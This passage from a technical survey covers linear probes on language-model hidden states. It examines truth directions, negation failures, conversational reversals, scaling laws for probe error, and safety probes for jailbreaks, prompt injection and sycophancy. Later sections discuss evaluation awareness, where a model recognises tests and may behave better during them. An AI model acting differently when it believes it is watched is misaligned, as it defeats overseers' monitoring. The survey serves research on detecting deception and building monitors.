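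The meaning of a high control score is less clear. Hewitt and Liang treat the random tags as something that only the probe can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because a representation that clearly encodes word identity makes random tags easy for any probe to learn. This is less of a problem when comparing model sizes, because a control score that rises with size is a warning whether the cause is the probe's extra weights or the model's clearer encoding of word identity.

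Another problem is that differences in accuracy shrink as both scores approach 100%. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio for its regression tasks, 1 − (probe error / control error), which doesn't shrink in this way.

### Description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure in 2020, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each, assuming two equally common labels. Both sides fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then refit on everything sent so far. If the probe gave the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1.

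This means a probe gains nothing by fitting random labels it has already seen. It may perfectly separate 2,000 examples labeled by coin flip, but sending those labels still takes at least 2,000 bits on average. The code is short only if the probe predicts the remaining labels well after seeing a few.

Wu and Wei point out that the code length is the sum of a probe's losses along its learning curve. They computed no code lengths and ran no control tasks, but they measured learning curves. Probes on larger Qwen2.5 models generally needed far fewer labels, even though they had more weights. A probe's freedom to fit the labels is hard to accept as the only explanation. Larger models could still encode more information about the concepts, which would help because labels are easier to learn from when they match information the model encodes.

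*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the broader problems with probing from Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 survey. Probe scores are hard to compare across tasks, depend on the probe's design and the quirks of the dataset, and show correlation rather than causation. Shen and colleagues give the example of a probe for grammatical category that may only be detecting word identity, since many words nearly always belong to one category. One remedy, conditional probing, compares a probe that gets only the words with one that gets both the words and the hidden state. Only the improvement from adding the hidden state counts as evidence about it.

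### How far this explains the LLaMA-2 results

Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of its dataset, which is 1,584 statements for one kind of number comparison and 3,168 for both kinds together. The three LLaMA-2 models have widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192, all larger than either number of statements. If the hidden states are in general position, a probe can fit any labelling of those statements at all three sizes, so separability can't explain why probes transferred better on the 13B and 70B models than on the 7B model. The 13B model is also only 25% wider than the 7B.

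Width is an even weaker explanation for the PCA plots, because a straight line can separate almost none of the possible ways to label 1,980 points in a plane as true or false. When true and false statements separate in such a plot, the cause is structure in the hidden states.

A more serious alternative explanation is that larger models know more. Marks and Tegmark tried to exclude this by keeping their statements simple. They also argue that being better at judging statements doesn't obviously mean that probes on larger models should generalise better. Their case holds reasonably well for the simple datasets, but the average accuracies also include messier claims about companies and other facts, which the 7B model may know less about.

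Difference-in-means probes did worse than the other two probing methods on the 7B model but about as well on the larger models, so a study that used only difference-in-means would have found a bigger gain from size. The choice of token probably didn't favour the largest model, though. When Marks and Tegmark swapped hidden states in the 70B model, the full stop carried information about the whole statement for cities but not for translations.

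Neither width nor knowledge of numbers explains the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations at 13B and 70B. Sceptics have a stronger case against the claim that this transfer keeps improving as models get larger.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

- Leave out whole topics. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, did this with stories about blame, fitting probes on seven types of scenario and testing them on an eighth.
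- Compare each transferred probe with one fitted on the new topic itself. Marks and Tegmark included such a baseline. If both improve equally, the model may only know more about the topic, whereas a shrinking gap suggests a more general direction.
- Hold width fixed, either by comparing models of equal width or by compressing all hidden states to the same number of dimensions. A gain that survives can't come from the number of probe weights, but it could still come from knowledge.
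- Use only facts that the smallest model already judges correctly, as Wu and Wei did when they built their sycophancy dataset. If knowledge explains the trend, most of the gain should disappear.
- Run control tasks and word-only baselines at every size. If the control scores rise as fast as the real ones, memorisation or retained wording is a sufficient explanation.
- Fit the same probes on untrained models of each width. Any improvement with width there can't come from learned concepts.
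- Steer with the probe's direction and with a control direction from shuffled labels, as Yu and colleagues did. If the model never uses the information that the probe reads, the two should have similar effects.

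## The case that concept directions stay tied to context

On the third view, even in a large model, a probe may detect something that matches truth in the text used to fit it but not in other text. The evidence comes from changes that should not stop a probe from working if it detects a general concept, such as adding a "not", misspelling a few words or asking the same question late in a long conversation.

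### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt some truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. The probes were small neural networks, more flexible than linear probes, that read late layers of Meta's LLaMA 30B. They were trained on plain statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of their training, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts.

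A probe that could not detect truth would score about 50%. A lower score suggests that the probes had learned something that tends to flip when a "not" appears. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the un-negated versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, and they concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

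Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. Let τ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. They approximate a statement's hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average for the topic. G is a general truth direction. P points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones.

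The direction from false to true is therefore G + P for plain statements and G − P for negated ones. If P is longer than G, a probe fitted only on plain statements ranks negated ones backwards, as in Marks and Tegmark's account, which has association in place of P. Bürger and colleagues estimate G and P from data. Equal numbers of plain and negated statements would cancel P, but negated statements made up only about 3% of Levinstein and Herrmann's larger training set (if they used every statement). A difference-in-means direction would have been roughly G + 0.93P, so it isn't surprising that the extra examples helped so little.

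When Bürger and colleagues tested on a topic left out of training, G separated true from false statements well with or without a "not", while P misclassified nearly all the negated ones. G also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", which the training data didn't include. A classifier built from the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. So a direction's failure on negation doesn't show that the model lacks a general one. But the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show whether G becomes more prominent with size.

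Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They fitted probes on plain statements about six topics, tested the probes on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Llama model | Topics that transferred, base version | Topics that transferred, chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
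| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

This is the most direct evidence that truth directions transfer better in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found a similar trend when they tested probes on statements joined with "and" or "or". Greater knowledge does not obviously explain the negation result, because the training and test statements contained the same facts, and ignorance would push AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it. Width does not obviously explain the jump from no topics to four between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B either, because the two models have the same width and are almost the same size. Something about the newer model's training must have caused the jump, so Bao and colleagues are right to describe the trend as one of capability.

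However, the threshold for success is so low that an AUROC of 0.51 passes, and a small rotation of the truth direction can move a topic from failure to success. Bao and colleagues also read the 13B model at layer 13, probably before the point where Marks and Tegmark saw its directions for plain and negated city statements align. At the layer chosen for the 7B model, it barely separated true from false statements for most topics. Some of the failures could therefore come from reading a model at too early a layer.

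Models' answers have also become more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models act coherently enough that one can predict their behavior from an underlying set of beliefs, which was not necessarily true of early models. The paper leaves open whether the hidden states must represent such beliefs linearly.

### Properties that resemble truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also have a conceptual objection, which better results on negation would not resolve. Researchers need to train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and these are usually easy to verify, widely believed and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe could therefore be detecting one of these properties rather than truth, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledged. Such a probe would misclassify only statements that people dispute or get wrong, which are the ones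 where a truth probe would be most useful.

Training a probe without labels does not solve this. One method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to 1 and are far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B, accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe met both requirements by detecting the word "not". At the last layer, it gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

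Their general argument is that many properties besides truth obey the laws of probability. For any statement x and property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for whether a statement is both true and widely believed is as coherent as a probe for truth alone. A follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), treats accuracy and coherence as separate requirements that a representation can each meet to a greater or lesser degree.

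More varied training data can make a probe less dependent on context. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and found that adding more kinds of data helped it transfer, while the number of examples mattered less. This may be because each dataset has its own shortcuts, and few of them work across all the datasets. But adding datasets wouldn't rule out a shortcut that goes with truth in every statement people can label, such as being widely believed. The result also doesn't establish whether probes on larger models need less varied training data.

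Bao and colleagues tested a bigger change of context. They trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for questions with proposed answers, including exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that they hadn't learned something specific to short statements. They also transferred to questions whose right answer depends on a passage in the prompt. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. Discarding the fifth that the probe didn't rate as true raised this to 64%.

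So a truth direction can transfer from statements to questions, although the gain on trivia was modest. The question-answering tests covered only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they can't show a trend with model size. Bao and colleagues accept part of the conceptual objection. They think their probes probably track the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, which they note could matter for a system that knows more than people do.

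*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies with worse results, in which truth probes failed on new datasets, tasks or subject areas. It also cites one in which they transferred between tasks that require similar skills. These mixed results fit Ying and colleagues' proposal that models have both broad and narrow truth directions.

### Unfamiliar wording

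Haller and colleagues asked whether the hidden states themselves still separate true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unusual. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely.

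On simple statements in their ordinary form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as perplexity rose, and this held across most of the ten models and four datasets. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop well, because scores on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form started higher but fell about as steeply.

The 70B model did worst. The table gives the slope for linear probes on three Llama models, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

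| Dataset | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true/false statements | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.98 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.64 | −0.42 | −2.14 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.77 | −0.87 | −1.42 |
| MMLU | −1.13 | −1.89 | −3.35 |

The slopes may not be comparable across model sizes, so this result is doubtful evidence against the idea that larger models form more robust concepts. Each slope measures the loss in AUROC per unit of perplexity, and perplexity is usually lower for larger models. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.78 in two models, while perplexity rises by 100 in one and by 40 in the other. The second slope is two and a half times as steep, even though the losses are identical. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope can't be below −1, so differences in scale probably remain.

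The trend also depends heavily on one model. OLMo 2 shows no consistent difference between 7B and 13B, and the linear probe's slopes for Gemma 3 are close to zero at both 4B and 12B. Several of those slopes are exactly zero with no measurable error, which more likely means that the probe never worked than that the model was perfectly robust. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the models whether each statement was correct, the 70B Llama was slightly more robust than the smaller ones.

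Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the altered text, so a lower score shows that truth is harder to decode from such text, but not that the truth direction has moved. If a model can't make out a sentence with a punctuation mark every five characters, it has no truth value to represent in any direction. I expect a probe trained only on ordinary text to do even worse, but testing that would require applying one to the altered versions at each model size.

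Negation caused no problems in this experiment. Haller and colleagues infer that the earlier failures came from the trained probes and not from the models' representations, whereas Bao and colleagues attribute them to inconsistency inside the models. Both explanations can be right if truth lies along G + P in plain statements and G − P in negated ones. A newly trained probe would then work well on either kind, but a probe trained on only one kind would fail to transfer to the other.

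### Changes of task format

Directions for tasks raise the same problem. A prompt might show a model a few pairs of opposites, such as "big → small", and leave it to complete another pair. Earlier researchers extracted a function vector from such prompts by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention step. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states while it reads a new prompt can make it perform the task without examples.

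A vector for "opposite" should be the same whether the question is open or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with prompts about opposites and categories. For open questions, function vectors clustered by concept, even across languages. Multiple-choice prompts formed a separate cluster that mixed opposites and categories, so the vectors reflected the format more than the concept.

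This might have been because of how researchers choose the heads. The usual method copies each head's output into a scrambled prompt and picks the heads that most increase the probability of the right answer. This favours heads that help produce a letter or a word in the required form. Opiełka and colleagues instead looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. They added the outputs of the top three such heads to get what they call a concept vector. Its average similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where identical vectors score 1.

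Choosing three heads out of the thousands in the 70B model will make the result look somewhat more consistent than it is. But the concept vectors also changed the model's behaviour. When Opiełka and colleagues mixed two tasks in one prompt, adding a concept vector for opposites pushed the model towards that task, and concept vectors taken from other formats carried over better than function vectors did. The effect was weak without examples in the prompt, and the vectors worked best at ten times their normal strength. A shared concept can therefore be present in a model while making up only a small part of the hidden state that a probe reads.

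They found no such shared vector for "previous" and "next". The heads grouped these prompts by whether the prompts used words or letters, or by familiar sequences such as the days of the week. So even a 70B model had general representations of some relations but not others. They did not break down the similarity scores by model size, so it is unclear whether the larger model's concept vectors were any more general.

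### Reversals during a conversation

The most surprising failures occur within a single context window. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with equal numbers of factual "yes" and "no" answers. They ran the model on each question with both answers and read the hidden state at the answer token. A linear probe fitted on most of the general questions then gave a score φ to each question and answer. Their main measure is

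margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

The margin is positive when the probe tends to rank the factual answer higher, and negative when it tends to rank that answer lower.

In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. The margin turned negative for general facts, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore included opposite-day prompts in the training data, so the probe had to find a direction that tracked facts under both instructions.

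The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After the chakra conversation, the probe ranked non-factual answers about chakras above factual ones. General facts kept roughly their original margins. The model's answers changed in much the same way:

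| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (either conversation) |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The labels for consciousness are debatable because nobody can simply check whether a model has experiences, but the same reversal occurs in the chakra conversation, where the questions are less ambiguous. It also made little difference which model wrote the replies. Gemma's directions reversed both when Lampinen and colleagues replayed another model's side of the consciousness discussion and when Gemma wrote its own replies.

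Whether this counts against abstraction depends on how the statements are labelled. A direction that worked at the start of the conversation fails by the end if the label is truth about the world, but it may have worked throughout if the label is what the model's character would accept as true. In the Othello model, relabelling the pieces removed a similar apparent reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, and their other experiments support it. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin partway back. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would be harder to undo so quickly.

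But the direction doesn't simply track what is true in the story. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that civilisation barely changed. A story about a conscious language model had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had. This makes sense if the model distinguishes telling a story from playing a character. Someone who has just told a ghost story can still say that ghosts don't exist, but an actor playing the ghost would have to leave the role to say so.

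On this reading, the reversal is evidence against a context-free direction for facts about the world, but much weaker evidence against abstraction. One direction seems to cover general facts, opposite day and both sides of an argument, if truth is judged from the speaker's position. A direct test would be to relabel every question from that position and measure the probe's AUROC again. The distinction does little to help someone using the probe as a lie detector, because the probe would still rate false claims about chakras as factual.

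The reversals were also stronger in larger models. They were clear at 27B, somewhat weaker at 12B and almost absent at 4B. The role-play account predicts this pattern, because a model has to follow a conversation well before the conversation can change its role. If size made a direction for worldly facts more stable, the reversals should have been weaker in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of size from that of the 4B model's weaker grasp of context. They compared sizes only within Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even with no conversation, so a reversal on those questions couldn't be measured.

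## How probe error changes with model size

Marks and Tegmark studied three LLaMA-2 models, too few to show the shape of a trend. In October 2026, Wu and Wei published results for 20 base models (models that only continue text, before any training as assistants) from five families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They wanted to help developers, who have to fit new safety probes for every new model, predict how accurate a probe can get and how many labels it needs. Their measurements are also the most detailed evidence so far on how linear decodability changes with model size.

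### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Most publicly available safety datasets were too easy or too small to measure how probe error changes with model size. Wu and Wei probed 26 of them. On the 14 where they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which is based only on which words a text contains, that classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of those 14, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.90 with 32 labels, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. The same problem arises outside safety. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models separate the most abstract from the most concrete prompts even in shallow layers, while finer distinctions are harder.

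Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled training examples. They used minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

| Dataset | What the two texts share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A subject and a relation, such as the military branch someone served in | The answer, which is true or false |
| Sycophancy | The way a user presents a claim, and an assistant's agreement | Whether the claim is true |
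| Policy violation | Some content and the question of whether it breaks a rule | The rule |
| General harm | Much of the wording of a request | A few words, such as "twenty pound" or "stage money" before "notes" |
| Jailbreak | Text meant to make a model comply, such as a role-play, and a refusal | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads, and a refusal | The request hidden in it |

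Some shortcuts remain. Claude wrote the general harm pairs, and it used "never" far more often in harmful requests and "own" far more often in harmless ones. After Wu and Wei edited the pairs, "never" still appeared only in the harmful request in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. This cue is weak in a set of about 523,000 pairs, but a probe can learn weak cues from a million labels.

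The truth test is stricter than an ordinary split between training and test data. Its statements cover 37 relations, and Wu and Wei kept the test relations, such as a person's spouse and a film's original language, out of training. A probe that had learned a separate cue for each training relation would fail on them, so the truth results measure some transfer as well as decodability. The sycophancy dataset has the same split.

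This is a modest kind of transfer, though, because all the statements come from one database and have the same plain form, without negation. Some relations are also very similar, such as "the language of" and "the original language of", which makes the test easier if one of them is in training. Two test relations contain spelling cues, and a classifier without a language model reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the one for given names. For example, the spelling of "Genichi Kawakami" suggests that his given name is Gen'ichi rather than Angelo. Most importantly, Wu and Wei don't compare the error on unseen relations with the error on familiar ones. Without that comparison, a fall in error with model size could mean that the direction has become more general or that larger models know more of the facts.

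### The size law

Wu and Wei fitted two kinds of probe. The first is an ordinary linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The second, taken from Anthropic's jailbreak-blocking system Constitutional Classifiers++, uses every layer to score each token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5 7B, this all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless noted otherwise.

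With a million labels, the error on a model with N billion parameters is roughly

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls as models grow. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log N, so the points should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For the concept of truth on Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216. The measured errors, from 0.18 on the 0.5B model down to 0.056 on the 72B model, all lie within 0.012 of the fitted line.

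Under a power law, each doubling of model size cuts the error by the same proportion. For Qwen2.5, each doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or about 0.86. Halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large (2^(1/0.216)). The trend is easy to miss in AUROC because the scores get closer together as they approach 1.

| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Effect of a doubling on truth error | Growth needed to halve the error |
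|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | × 0.76 | about 6 times |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | × 0.79 | about 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | × 0.86 | about 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | × 0.89 | about 54 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | × 0.93 | about 780 times |

The last column extends some of the lines far beyond the data, so it is useful only for comparing slopes. Families also differ at a given size. On the fitted lines, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters has about the same truth error as a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. Something about the newer family's design or training seems to lower the error as much as a roughly eightfold increase in size would, so parameter count is at best a proxy for whatever lowers the error.

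The slope also depends on the concept. Across the six tasks on Qwen2.5, α ranges from 0.16 for policy violation to 0.41 for general harm. It is 0.21 for jailbreaks, although most of the jailbreak requests come from the general harm dataset. On the fitted lines, the error for plain requests falls from about 0.07 on the 0.5B model to 0.01 on the 72B, while the error for requests inside a jailbreak falls from 0.20 to 0.07. The difference between the two errors halves, but their ratio grows from about 3 to about 8, so jailbreak wrappers could be said to matter less in larger models or more, depending on which measure is used. Wu and Wei fitted a separate probe to each dataset, so these results don't measure transfer. Applying the probe for plain requests to wrapped ones at every model size would test abstraction.

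With a million truth labels, probing all layers and tokens instead of a single hidden state at the end of the prompt lowers the error by 0.08 on Qwen2.5 0.5B, but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. In the larger models, that one hidden state holds almost everything a linear probe can extract from all the layers and tokens. Information about truth seems to be concentrated in one place in larger models and more spread out in smaller ones. This fits the claim that larger models represent truth more linearly, but it doesn't directly show how general the representation is.

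### The label law

With fewer labels, a probe's error lies somewhere between chance and E(N), which acts as a floor. If D is the number of labels, Wu and Wei's second law is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels, D, grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the floor. The error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach the halfway point. For truth on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,430.

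Take the 14B model, which has 14.77 billion parameters, and 3,000 labels:

1. The floor is 0.147 × 14.77^(−0.216) = 0.082.
2. The remaining fraction is 3,430 / (3,430 + 3,000 × 3.84) = 0.23.
3. The predicted error is 0.082 + 0.418 × 0.23 = 0.18.

The measured curve matches this calculation, with error falling to 0.20 at about 2,100 labels and to 0.15 at about 3,700. For the 32B model, the same calculation gives an error of 0.14 with 3,000 labels, but the measured error did not fall to 0.20 until 4,700 labels.

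| Qwen2.5 model | Labels to cover half the distance, measured curve | The same, from B/√N | Labels to reach an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,760 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,950 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 846 | 890 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 600 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 | 480 |

The halfway point falls from about 8,200 labels in the smallest model to about 240 in the largest. We would expect this if truth accounts for more of the variation between hidden states in larger models, because a probe could then find the truth direction from a few examples. Storing more facts would have a similar effect. When a model hasn't stored whether a statement is true, that statement's label gives the probe very little information, so the probe needs more labels if the model is missing many facts.

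### Where the trend breaks down

The trend in the table is also uneven. The 7B model needs about twice as many labels as the 3B model to reach 0.20, and the 32B model needs more than twice as many as the 14B. The 7B and 32B models are also both slightly worse than the size law predicts. Across the 70 combinations of model and label count for truth on Qwen2.5, the label law's predictions are typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115, which is larger than the floor for most of the models.

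Wu and Wei tested how much the slope depends on the choice of model sizes. When they fitted the size law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The negative value means that in one of the six steps the larger model had the higher error. With three neighbouring models, α was always positive but still ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and it stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Of the other four families, only Qwen3.5 covers such a range. A study with two or three sizes can easily find a steep trend, a flat one or a reversal within the same family.

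The fitted error falls with model size in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families, with α between 0.04 and 0.63. The slopes are flattest for policy violation, where α is 0.04 for the Gemma 4 models and below 0.1 for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. At α = 0.04, a model six times as large has only about 7% less error.

Wu and Wei suspect that the policy labels are noisier than the others, because they mix human votes, category lists and judgements by language models. Noise can hide a trend, because if a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, even a perfect probe has an error of ε at any model size. But Wu and Wei fitted curves that allow for such a floor on Qwen2.5, and for policy violation the best fit put the floor at no more than 0.002, with an upper bound of about 0.02. Noise therefore seems to be a partial explanation at most. Deciding whether a text falls under a particular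 rule may depend on something that grows slowly with model size in these families.

### Problem difficulty and sudden gains in ability

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted such a curve to probe scores before Wu and Wei did. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, they probed 60 models for the difficulty of maths and coding problems, and fitted a power law to 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. Their exponents were much smaller than Wu and Wei's, at 0.066 for coding problems and 0.045 for competition maths, both rated from human results. For school maths problems rated by how often language models solve them, the exponent was only 0.020, and size explained 12% of the variation. A concept can seem not to improve with size because its labels don't match anything the models represent. Lugoloobi and Russell trained and tested each probe on problems from the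 same collection, so their trend shows how decodability changes with size.

A smooth trend in probe error might also hide sudden changes in what models can do. *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, compares linear decodability with accuracy on 27 subjects from the MMLU exam benchmark, using 37 models from eight families. Where accuracy on a subject jumped between one size and the next, linear decodability tended to change around the same point. Decodable information also appeared in earlier layers, while its peak moved to deeper ones. The relationship was a matter of degree and varied between families. These probes also measure decodability, and the result is consistent with larger models having more knowledge for a probe to read.

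### Place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the 7B, 13B and 70B LLaMA-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from their names. Between the 7B and 70B models, the share of variance that the probes explained rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world and from 0.56 to 0.75 for the dates of news headlines.

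However, a probe can score well even if the model has no internal map. If the hidden states contain a separate feature for each country, a latitude probe can weight each feature by that country's latitude and so place every city near the middle of the right country. The probe would have learned those latitudes from its training labels, using the hidden states only to identify which country each city is in.

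Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving out a whole country, New York borough or year at a time. For each item, their error measure is the share of other items whose predictions land closer to that item's true answer than its own prediction does, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Items | Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country in training | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
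| | Country left out | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| Places in New York | Borough in training | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.262 |
| | Borough left out | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| News headlines | Year in training | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| | Year left out | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

The probes do far better than chance on unseen countries, so the models have more than a list of members. But the gap between the two tests doesn't shrink with model size, though it should if larger models had more general representations of place and time. For countries the gap is 0.10 at 7B and 0.09 at 70B, while for boroughs and years it widens. The 70B model is better on unseen years largely because it is better on all years. In tests that left out whole types of item, such as books or natural landmarks, the gap narrowed with model size for places in the United States but widened for entertainment.

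### Grammaticality

The best evidence that generality grows with size comes from grammaticality, a concept unrelated to facts. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted difference-in-means directions, which can't easily fit noise, in the last layer of each model, using example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested each direction on 67 datasets from another benchmark, each covering one kind of grammatical error. A direction succeeded on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than directions fitted on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points.

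Success ranged from 13.4% of the datasets (9 of 67) on Pythia-14m to 94.0% (63 of 67) on Qwen3 14B. In a stricter experiment, Li and Kim fitted each direction on a single kind of error and tested it on 40 datasets. For readings taken at the end of the sentence, model size explained 59% of the variation in success between models. Directions were on average 6.6 points more accurate on the kind of error they came from than on other kinds. This gap was largest in the small and medium-sized models and shrank in larger ones, whereas the place and time results show no such shrinking.

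When Li and Kim fitted the directions on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the directions didn't just track sentence probability.

These results still call for caution. The bar for success is low, and in the five models with the strongest results, successful directions averaged only about 67% accuracy in English. The smallest models are also mostly from older families with less training data. In the stricter experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest success rate, ahead of larger models from other families. Still, the test covers transfer across many kinds of error and many model sizes, and knowledge of facts about the world can't explain its result. Knowledge of particular grammatical rules could explain part of it, because a model that hasn't learned a rule can't represent whether a sentence breaks it.

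### Evaluation awareness

Some researchers have probed whether models distinguish tests from real use, since a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported a power law across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They took difference-in-means directions from 203 artificial examples and applied them to 400 prompts from a different dataset, which has the form of a transfer test.

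Their scoring is generous, though. They used the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranks every prompt backwards counts as perfect, and they picked the best layer using the same test prompts they reported results on. With 400 prompts, even a useless probe's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, and a deeper model has more layers, so its best layer is more likely to score well by chance. They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing possible benchmark contamination, and their appendix shows that these models didn't follow the trend.

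Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test with more model sizes per family and found no general law.

| Model | Best AUROC | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% |
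| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% |

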